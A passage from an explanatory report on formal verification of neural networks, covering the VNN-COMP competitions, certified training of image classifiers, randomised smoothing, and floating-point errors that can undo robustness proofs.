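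In the example, splitting at x = 0 simply shortened the range of x. Splitting on a neuron deep inside a network doesn't simply shorten the input ranges, because whether the neuron is on depends on all the inputs in a complicated way. α,β-CROWN adds such conditions to the calculation through a second set of adjustable numbers, the β in its name. Suppose a case assumes x ≥ 0 and we want an upper limit on −x. If we ignore the assumption, the limit is 1. But wherever x ≥ 0, adding βx for some positive β never lowers the value, so the maximum of −x + βx over the whole range is also a valid limit. Setting β to 1 brings the limit down to 0, the correct answer.

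The team has kept adding to α,β-CROWN. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a technique that reuses results from cases the tool has already proved. If no counterexample exists with one neuron on and another off, the tool can rule out that combination everywhere else. A technique from 2025 discards parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample, which more than halved the running time on one family of control problems. For small networks, the tool can also pass the problem to the commercial optimiser Gurobi.

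A 2026 entry gives an idea of how much the splitting contributes. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote as a deliberately minimal baseline, searches for a counterexample, calculates linear bounds, optimises the slopes and then stops without splitting. In the example, it would have stopped at 0.75. It proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. Over the whole main track, SuperSimple produced 544 proofs and found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,982 and 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap in proofs has other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and some benchmarks leave out the problems that plain linear bounds can solve. Even so, finding violations seems to need much simpler methods than proving there are none.

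### How the competition works

Each task in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, and the rules set a total of six hours for each benchmark. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Entrants can choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics card, or one with fewer cores and a graphics card. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, which is modest hardware for machine learning.

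A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Running out of time or answering "unknown" scores nothing. One mistake cancels fifteen correct answers, so entrants have a strong reason to leave doubtful cases open. Until 2023 faster tools also earned a bonus, but since 2024 speed within the time limit has not affected the score.

When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. Nobody checks the proofs, so a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

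The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up the results. This prevents a benchmark with a thousand easy instances from deciding the contest, but it means a perfect score doesn't require solving everything. On one 2026 benchmark, α,β-CROWN received 100 for settling 38 of 60 instances because no other tool did better. The number of instances settled is a better guide to what verifiers can do.

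### Results from 2020 to 2026

The first edition was a friendly event without a ranking, meant to standardise and share benchmarks, according to SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two tools. The group also supplied three of the networks, all trained to read handwritten digits. From 2021 the competition required common file formats for networks and specifications, so that every tool could attempt the same problems.

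By 2022 there were 12 benchmarks, half of them about the robustness of image classifiers. For 2024, Brix and colleagues report 12 regular benchmarks, 8 extended ones and eight teams. α,β-CROWN came first and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came second. Two names from the field's early years also ranked. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex from Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and Haoze Wu, finished third, and a tool by Armando Tacchella's group in Genoa finished sixth.

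In 2025 the competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It left 124 unsettled, or less than 5%. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, followed with 2,437 settled.

The overall success rate reflects the mix of problems more than performance on any particular kind of network. A single benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 of the instances, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. The networks in safeNLP are tiny, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons and an input of 30 numbers that summarise a sentence. All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN left open involved networks that classify images.

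The 2026 edition was larger, with 24 regular benchmarks and 3,373 instances. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* gives these totals for the leading tools on the regular track:

| Tool | Settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |

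Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It combines most of the field's published techniques, including slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Bak's older tool nnenum, which his group had developed over several years, settled 1,378 instances in the same competition. An AI system could evidently assemble a near-winning verifier from known techniques. It is less clear whether it also found anything new, as the entry describes its splitting method only as "maybe new".

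The tools are still improving on comparable problems. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 64.5% of the instances in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses photographs, and in 2026 it settled 80%. The two years probably used different samples of images, because benchmark proposers generate instances from a random seed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

The networks in the competition have stopped growing. The largest in 2026 was VGG16, an image classifier designed in 2014 with 138 million parameters (the weights and constants set during training). It has been in the competition since 2022.

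### Why the number of parameters misleads

α,β-CROWN settled every VGG16 instance in 2025, yet it failed on more than a third of those for networks about two thousand times smaller. The table gives its results on ten of that year's benchmarks, in order of network size. "Free inputs" are the input values that the specification allows to vary.

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Free inputs | Settled |
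|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | sort sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 (100%) |
| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 (100%) |
| ViT | classify images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |
| ReluSplitter | various tasks, rewritten to be harder to verify | 13,000–625,000 | 5 to about 3,000 | 171 of 220 (78%) |
| CORA | classify digits and small photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 153 of 180 (85%) |
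| TinyImageNet | classify photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | classify photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 (64.5%) |
| TLL Verify Bench | compute randomly generated functions | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| cGAN | generate road images and estimate distances | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 (100%) |
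| VGG16 | classify photographs | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The networks in TLL Verify Bench have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the square of possible inputs into small pieces and bound the network on each one. Halving both sides ten times gives about a million pieces, which a computer can manage. With 3,072 inputs, halving every range just once gives 2<sup>3072</sup> pieces, so the verifier has to split neurons instead. Linear bounds also tend to be looser with more free inputs, because each one adds a term to the sum that ε multiplies. Many of the 67 million parameters are zero because the proposer had to rearrange the networks into a form that most tools could read.

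The cGAN networks are a less artificial case. Each one generates a camera image of a vehicle ahead and then estimates the distance to that vehicle. Five numbers determine all of the image's thousands of pixel values: the intended distance and four that control the surroundings. The verifier therefore has to consider only the images that those numbers can produce.

The same consideration makes the VGG16 result somewhat less impressive. Stanley Bak's 18 specifications for the network each concern one photograph, and they range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values of the image. The tools had an average of 20 minutes for each specification. α,β-CROWN proved 17 and found a counterexample to the other. This shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, which was the purpose of the benchmark, but it is not evidence that VGG16 is robust in general.

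As with Reluplex, the difficulty comes from undecided neurons, which could be either on or off. In the worked example, if x can lie only between 0.6 and 1, both neurons are always on, so y is exactly 1 − x and needs no approximation. A smaller perturbation radius therefore makes the same network easier to verify. With a small enough radius, almost every neuron in a huge network is decided from the start.

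ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, tests this directly. It takes a network from an older benchmark and rewrites it to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which gives the verifier more to split. For example, a neuron that is always on and passes on a value z between 1 and 3 can be replaced by two undecided neurons, because z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z). α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the resulting benchmark, which includes rewritten versions of the ACAS Xu networks that it solves completely in their original form.

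Two networks of the same design can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, depending on how they were trained. For a 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained image classifiers with a method meant to make them provable, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The tool ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for a network trained and tested at a radius of 2/255, but on only 1.3% for one of the same design trained and tested at 8/255, even though the region around each image was much larger. The more demanding training presumably left fewer borderline cases, but it also reduced the share of ordinary images classified correctly from 83.5% to 57.2%.

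Kaulen also tried wider versions of both networks. The share of timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3% at the smaller radius and hardly changed at the larger one. So a network's size affects how often verification times out, but how much depends on how the network was trained.

The percentages in the table also depend on how the proposers chose their instances. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that plain linear bounds could verify, to make the benchmark harder. For ViT, they also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample. The 64.5% and 62.5% are therefore success rates on the images that remained, and are weak evidence of how a verifier would do on an ordinary set of images. The ACAS Xu instances were not filtered in this way.

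### Who wins when nobody tunes the tools

Entrants see the benchmarks before they submit. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool versions, which left entrants more than seven weeks to adapt their tools to the benchmarks. The organisers generate the final instances later, so entrants can't prepare the answers in advance, but they can choose different settings for each type of problem, and most do.

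König and colleagues studied how well verifiers work for an ordinary user who runs them without adjusting them. They collected 79 image classifiers, 38 for small colour photographs and 41 for handwritten digits, and ran several verifiers on them, using about one year of graphics-processor time and 16 years of ordinary processor time in total. No tool was best on everything. The leading ones often solved different instances, so a user would do better to run several than to rely on the strongest. They found the same pattern when they reanalysed the 2022 competition. On fully connected networks, nnenum and a rival called PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not.

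That study covered an earlier generation of tools, and α,β-CROWN's lead on some benchmarks has since become very large. But the point about tuning still holds. The organisers list reducing tuning among their aims for future editions, and NeuralSAT's developers advertise that their tool runs on all the benchmarks without any tuning.

### A small community and what it chose to study

The field is small. Its mailing list, vnn-list, contains 27 conversations from April 2019 to February 2026, mostly announcements of workshops and the competition. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, though one withdrew, and eleven teams submitted tools in 2026. Nearly all the teams come from universities or public research institutes, and some entries are the work of one person.

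The competition's organisers also take part in it. According to VNN-COMP, its general chairs in 2026 were Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Stanley Bak, whose groups entered two tools each. Counting the tools from Munich, Aachen and George Mason University, seven of the 13 entries came from teams that included an organiser, though the winning entry did not. This overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, and the organisers limit the risk by scoring automatically and publishing all the results.

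CEA-List and MathWorks paid the competition's computing costs in 2025, and MathWorks and a company called SafeIntelligence paid them in 2026. CEA-List and MathWorks both have a direct interest, because CEA-List develops PyRAT, one of the entries, and MathWorks sells MATLAB, which two other entries run on. The organisers also acknowledge research grants from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the German Research Foundation. No developer of frontier models appears among the entrants or funders in either year.

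Anyone can propose a benchmark, and some proposals come from people with a practical problem. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory contributed networks that plan the flow of electricity through a power grid, with specifications about voltage and line capacity. But teams that entered tools in the 2026 competition proposed at least 13 of its 24 regular benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team alone proposed seven, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

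Since 2024 the entrants have also voted on which benchmarks count. Benchmarks that at least half of them support go into the regular track, and those with fewer votes go into the extended track. An entrant has little reason to vote for a problem that its tool can't read, so the regular track tends to contain problems that existing tools can handle. In 2025 VGG16, the transformers, an object detector and the power grid were in the extended track. α,β-CROWN was the only tool with any results on two of that track's benchmarks. Seven of the track's nine benchmarks moved to the regular track a year later, which suggests that the other tools were catching up.

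Proposers often had to simplify their problems as well, and Kaulen and colleagues record several examples. One benchmark concerns networks that help a database find records. The original design uses several small networks, the first of which selects which of the others to run. Verifiers couldn't handle that selection step, so the proposers trained one larger network instead. The object detector is a version of the well-known YOLO system with most of its image-processing network replaced by a much smaller one. The power-grid specifications need sines and cosines, which the file format didn't allow, so the proposers built those calculations into the network.

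Local robustness suits these constraints well, because anyone with a trained classifier and labelled images can produce hundreds of instances with a short script. Ten of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 test the robustness of networks that classify images or detect objects. The competition has made verifiers much better at this problem, but it has done less to answer the harder question of what other properties a network should satisfy.

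The file format is becoming less of an obstacle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* introduced a new version that allows non-linear conditions, as well as specifications that involve several networks or several runs of the same one. Four of the six extended benchmarks existed only in the new format, and six of the 13 tools scored points on the extended track.

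## Image classifiers built to be provable

A verifier can prove only as much robustness as a network has, and proofs are hard to find when many neurons are undecided. Ordinary training addresses neither problem, so from about 2018 researchers began training networks to make proofs easy to find.

The main alternative to provable training was adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the current network and trains it on the altered images it misclassifies. This works well against the attacks the developer uses but proves nothing about others. In one example from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), an attack with 200 steps and ten restarts could not change a seemingly robust network's classification of a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found an alteration within the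 same radius that made the network classify it as a two.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) shows how far a network's resistance to attacks can exceed what a verifier can prove. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an adversarially trained network classified 88.2% of the test images correctly and withstood a strong suite of attacks on 73.3% at a radius of 2/255. A verifier allowed up to ten minutes per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. The network may well be robust on many of the others, but the verifier could not establish which.

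### Training against the worst case

Gowal and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, put the simplest verification method, interval bound propagation, inside the training loop. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Let every pixel value vary by up to ε, and calculate intervals layer by layer until each class has a lowest and a highest possible score.
2. Assemble the worst case that these intervals allow, in which the correct class gets its lowest score and every other class its highest.
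3. Calculate the usual training penalty twice, once for the ordinary scores and once for the worst case.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce a mixture of the two.

If z stands for the ordinary scores, ẑ for the worst-case scores and y for the correct class, the quantity to reduce is

L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y)

where κ sets the mixture and ℓ is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

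Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the scores 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The ordinary penalty is ln(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or about 0.13. If the intervals allow "cat" to fall to 2 and "dog" to rise to 2.5, the worst-case penalty is ln(1 + e<sup>0.5</sup>), or about 0.97. Weighting the two penalties equally (κ = ½) gives a total of 0.55. Training can lower this total by moving the scores apart or by narrowing the intervals. Once the lowest possible score for "cat" exceeds the highest possible score for "dog", the intervals prove that the classification is robust.

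Training on the full worst case from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues began with ordinary training (κ = 1 and ε = 0), then slowly lowered κ to ½ and raised ε to its target.

The method is fast, because calculating the intervals takes about as long as running the network twice. On a small network for handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with intervals and 8.5 with adversarial training. A method based on tighter bounds, which Eric Wong and colleagues had published earlier in 2018, took two minutes.

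Intervals work here, despite the poor limits they gave in the earlier worked examples, because those networks were fixed and here the weights can change. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights and b the constants. Because of the absolute value, positive and negative weights never cancel in the half-widths. For example, if an output subtracts x from x + 1, with x between 0 and 0.2, it always equals 1, but intervals only show that it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. A network that produces the 1 directly computes the same function with an exact interval, so the worst-case penalty favours it.

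On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.6% of the test images for a network trained this way, and a much slower exact solver raised that only to 32.0%. At 2/255, the solver made more difference, raising the certified share from 44.1% to 50.0%.

Training classifiers to be provable lowered their ordinary accuracy. DeepMind's CIFAR-10 classifier got 83.3% of unaltered test images right with normal training, but 49.5% with interval training for a radius of 8/255. On a version of ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, ordinary accuracy fell from 51.2% to 16.0%, and certified accuracy was 6.1% at a radius of 1/255. Guessing would score 0.1%, so the certified accuracy was above chance, but the classifier was too inaccurate to be useful.

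### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

Training with tighter bounds mostly gave worse results than training with loose ones, even though tighter bounds leave less slack for the network to compensate for. De Palma attributes the advantage of loose bounds to their smoothness and continuity.

Training follows the gradient of the penalty, so it needs a penalty that changes gradually as the weights change. Linear bounds often make the penalty jump, while interval limits do not. Linear bounds place a line below each undecided ReLU, and a common rule gives this line a slope of 1 if the upper limit u is further from zero than the lower limit l, and a slope of 0 otherwise. If l is −1 and u moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the line's value at the left end drops suddenly from 0 to −1. A tiny change in one weight can therefore make the final bound jump, and the gradient just before the jump does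 not reflect it.

Gowal and colleagues also benefited from their bound's speed, which let them train larger networks and try many more settings than a slower bound would have allowed. The fast bound's advantage may not last, however. De Palma cites recent work suggesting that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more, if researchers solve the difficulties of training them.

Later methods tried to recover the lost accuracy by training against a less pessimistic estimate of the worst case. SABR (2023) first runs an attack to find a damaging alteration, then calculates intervals only for a small box around it. MTL-IBP (2024) mixes the interval penalty with the penalty from adversarial training. Neither method produces a proof during training. Instead, a branch-and-bound verifier of the kind described in the previous section checks the finished network.

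These methods evidently need little of the interval penalty to make a network provable when the radius is small. In De Palma's runs of MTL-IBP, the penalty had a weight of 0.4% at a radius of 2/255 and 50% at 8/255.

De Palma's own method uses the adversarially trained network described above, which has good accuracy but almost no proofs, as a teacher. The method trains a second network with a mixture of attacks and intervals, plus a penalty for departing from the teacher's values in the last hidden layer. At 2/255, averaged over six runs, the method raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%.

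### Networks with a built-in speed limit

Another line of work builds classifiers that need no separate verifier. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. Suppose every class score has this property and the top score is ahead by m. A change to the image smaller than m/2 moves each score by less than m/2, so the top class stays the same. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such designs, explains that running the network once gives both the answer and the certificate.

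The hard part is building the network. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network, but ordinary layers aren't, and constraining them tends to make the network less capable. SortNet, a specialised design from 2022, has the best result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in De Palma's comparison. For distances measured in the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses only orthogonal weight matrices, which leave distances unchanged, as rotations do. Its largest networks have between one and two billion parameters. No branch-and-bound tool can prove robustness for networks near that size, but *LipNeXt*'s proofs require no search.

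### Randomised smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) certifies robustness without analysing the network at all. Its method turns any classifier f into a new one, g. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Earlier researchers had proposed the same construction with weaker guarantees.

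Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p<sub>A</sub> the probability that f gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the image with an ℓ₂ length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(p<sub>B</sub>))

can alter the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because 99% of the curve lies to the left of 2.326.

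If σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.99 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.01, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16. For scale, Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of length 1.0 could alter one value by 255 brightness steps, a hundred values by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Altering the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f classifies 99% of the original cloud as A, so we have to assume that the other 1% lies where it will reduce A's share most after the move. In that worst case, f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and classifies everything beyond it as B. Moving the cloud towards this boundary by a distance |δ| reduces A's share to Φ(2.326 − |δ|/σ). With σ = 0.5, a change of length 1 leaves A with Φ(0.326), or about 63%, so A still wins. The share falls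 to 50% at a length of about 1.16. A classifier with such a boundary is possible, so no formula that uses only the probabilities of A and B can certify a larger radius.

This argument holds whatever the size or design of f, which is why smoothing was the first certified method to work on full-resolution ImageNet.

### What the certificate covers, and what it costs

The guarantee applies only to g. The original network f may be as fragile as ever, and anyone who runs it without the noise has no protection. The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can calculate p<sub>A</sub> exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from samples and used a cautious lower limit. They capped the chance of a wrong certificate at 0.1% per image, which allows up to ten wrong certificates on average over 10,000 images. Smoothing is therefore not sound in the strict sense that Reluplex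 was meant to be.

Each certificate used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading answer and 100,000 more to estimate its probability. On ImageNet this took 110 seconds per image on one graphics card. The number of samples also caps the radius, though doubling it raises the cap only slightly. Even if all 100,000 copies give the same answer, they show only that p<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.99993 at this confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

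Answering without certifying takes much less computation. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force an abstention, without producing a wrong answer, by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. The speedup comes partly from replacing the network with a linear approximation around each image, so it isn't clear that its certificates guarantee as much as those of Cohen and colleagues.

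More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images to compensate, but ordinary accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

### The limit in high dimensions

Smoothing suits the ℓ₂ norm but does much worse if the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, the measure used in most of the competition's benchmarks. Changing each of an image's d values by ε produces a change of ℓ₂ length ε√d. A full-size ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, whose square root is 388, so the radius of 1.16 from the example covers only ε = 0.003, less than one brightness step out of 255.

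Changing the kind of noise doesn't solve this. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that if the noise on each value is independent, the largest ε that smoothing can certify at a given noise level shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Cohen and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem, pointing out that larger images tolerate more noise because a viewer can average over neighbouring pixels. If an image is four times as wide and four times as high, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and R can both be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the higher resolution leaves the certified ε unchanged.

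### Certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The table shows results on CIFAR-10, where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. CROWN-IBP combined intervals with linear bounds, and the 2021 entry is interval training with better starting weights and shorter schedules. The 2025 entry comes from CTBench, a benchmark of retuned older methods. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned them again with an automated search. Each row gives results for two networks, one for each value of ε.

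| Year | Method | Ordinary (2/255) | Certified (2/255) | Ordinary (8/255) | Certified (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Wong and colleagues | 68.3% | 53.9% | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| 2018 | Interval training | 70.2% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 54.0% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
| 2021 | Interval training, improved | 66.8% | 52.9% | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| 2022 | SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
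| 2023 | SABR | 79.2% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 35.1% |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.1% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 35.4% |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, retuned for CTBench | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| 2026 | Teacher and student (De Palma) | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |

Progress at 8/255 has stalled. ReLU networks gained half a percentage point of certified accuracy between 2021 and 2026, about the difference Kaulen and colleagues found between repeated runs of the same method. Plain interval training, properly tuned, reached 35.4% in their tests, level with methods five years newer, though the newer methods keep somewhat more ordinary accuracy. SortNet's 40.4% is a real advance, but it dates from 2022, and the only improvement De Palma mentions came from adding artificially generated training images.

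At a radius of 8/255, the main limit on certified accuracy is the networks' lack of robustness, so better verifiers would hardly help. De Palma's networks withstood attacks on 36.4% of images on average, and the verifier certified 35.1%. For nearly all the images it could not certify, either the network misclassified the original or the attack found a counterexample.

Progress has been better at 2/255. Certified accuracy rose by more than ten points in eight years and ordinary accuracy by 13. Since 2023, however, certified accuracy has risen by less than two points and ordinary accuracy by about two and a half.

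Even these figures are probably too favourable, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images, which are supposed to stay unseen. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search with separate images for tuning, the results on the test set were worse at both radii. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well the methods work on new images.

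Certified accuracy has improved more on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Their formula can't be improved, so later gains had to come from classifiers that cope better with noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found an easy way to get such a classifier. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71%. In 2026 Hu and colleagues reported up to 8% better certified accuracy at radius 1 than earlier Lipschitz networks, without any sampling. Large pretrained models have clearly helped here, which makes ImageNet under ℓ₂ the only part of the field where scale has helped with proofs.

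### Do small pixel changes matter?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned the purpose of this research by asking who the attacker is supposed to be. Papers often mentioned someone altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but a person who wants to cause a crash can cover the sign or knock it over, and has no reason to keep the change invisible. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, recolour it or take another one. Few realistic attackers must start from one particular image and stay within a tiny distance of it.

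The pictures in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's survey illustrate the problem. In one, changing a single pixel to green makes a network read a red traffic light as green, an example they concede is arguably artificial. In another, someone has physically modified the digit 3 on a traffic sign. The second attack is more plausible, and it changes a patch of pixels by far more than 8/255.

The usual reply is that robustness to small pixel changes is the simplest case of what any trustworthy classifier needs. A system that should ignore rain, glare and stickers should also ignore a change that nobody can see. If researchers can't prove the easy case, they have little hope of proving the harder ones. The mathematics also carries over, because interval and linear bounds work for any set of inputs that can be described with limits. The competition's cGAN benchmark, in which five numbers control a generated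 road scene, already uses them for changes with a physical meaning. Cohen and colleagues also wanted certificates because new attacks kept breaking defences that had looked solid.

The reply is right in principle that failing a necessary property is bad news, but it doesn't follow that satisfying the property is worth a large loss of accuracy, and the loss at 8/255 is large. De Palma's best ReLU network at that setting misclassifies 45% of unaltered photographs. Gilmer and colleagues observed that an attacker who is free to choose the input can try natural images until one is misclassified, which would take about two attempts against this network. The case for certified training is much stronger at 2/255, where the loss of accuracy is modest, though the protection covers only smaller changes to the image.

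The argument was still going on in 2025, when *Position* (2025) appeared with the subtitle "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

### From industrial laboratories to universities

Both founding papers had industrial backing. Gowal and colleagues worked at DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the smoothing paper, split his time between Carnegie Mellon University and the Bosch Center for AI. The 2026 papers come from universities. De Palma's is from the London School of Economics, Kaulen's from Aachen and Leiden, the one on billion-parameter Lipschitz networks from Carnegie Mellon, and the tutorial from Cagliari.

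The DeepMind researchers Rudy Bunel, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Robert Stanforth, who had worked on interval training in 2018, were among De Palma's co-authors on MTL-IBP in 2024. Others had moved to different problems by then. Sven Gowal and Pushmeet Kohli wrote the company's 2023 announcement of SynthID, a watermark for AI-generated images. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These careers suggest that companies gradually gave the subject less priority rather than deciding to close a team, but they are weak evidence of what the companies do internally.

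Gowal, Cohen, De Palma, Kaulen and their colleagues all report benchmark results, and none of them names a deployed classifier that relies on certified training or smoothing. Kaulen and colleagues still call a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness crucial to making certified training usable in practice. An operator who adopted it today would accept more mistakes on ordinary images in return for protection against an attack that may never happen. With smoothing, the operator would also have to run the network a hundred times or more for each answer.

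## Proofs that did not hold on real hardware

Almost every proof described so far concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers. Real computers use floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, and round the result of nearly every operation. The rounding errors are tiny and rarely affect how a network classifies an ordinary image. But a proof of robustness covers every input in a region, including any for which two classes have almost the same score, where a tiny error can change the answer.

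### Why the order of additions changes the result

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision. It can represent every whole number up to 2<sup>53</sup>, or 9,007,199,254,740,992, but just above that it can represent only even numbers. If a computer adds 1 to 2<sup>53</sup>, the exact result lies halfway between two numbers it can store, and the standard rule rounds it back down to 2<sup>53</sup>. Adding another 1 has the same effect, so (2<sup>53</sup> + 1) + 1 gives 2<sup>53</sup>. If the computer adds the two ones first, 2<sup>53</sup> + (1 + 1) gives 2<sup>53</sup> + 2, which is correct.

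A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the order depends on the machine. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small processing units and combines their partial sums. Different chips and software libraries divide the sum differently. Libraries also merge successive operations to save time, and the processor's scheduling can change the order from one run to the next. *TAO* (2025) lists these as reasons the same network gives slightly different outputs on different systems. Some libraries also calculate image-processing layers with mathematical shortcuts that round in different places.

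These differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). ONNX, a common file format for networks, records too little about how a network will run, and the first version of the competition's specification format had no way to state whether a network uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

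### Images that contradicted a proof

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns verification into an optimisation problem for the Gurobi solver. They trained two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. They ran each with five implementations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Two were for CPUs and three for GPUs, and all five calculate the same mathematical function.

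For each network, Jia and Rinard took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then searched the region around it for the input that came closest to changing the network's answer. They then tried altering that input's pixel values by up to 0.0000002 at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors changed the answer. When this worked, the network misclassified an image that MIPVerify had proved it would classify correctly.

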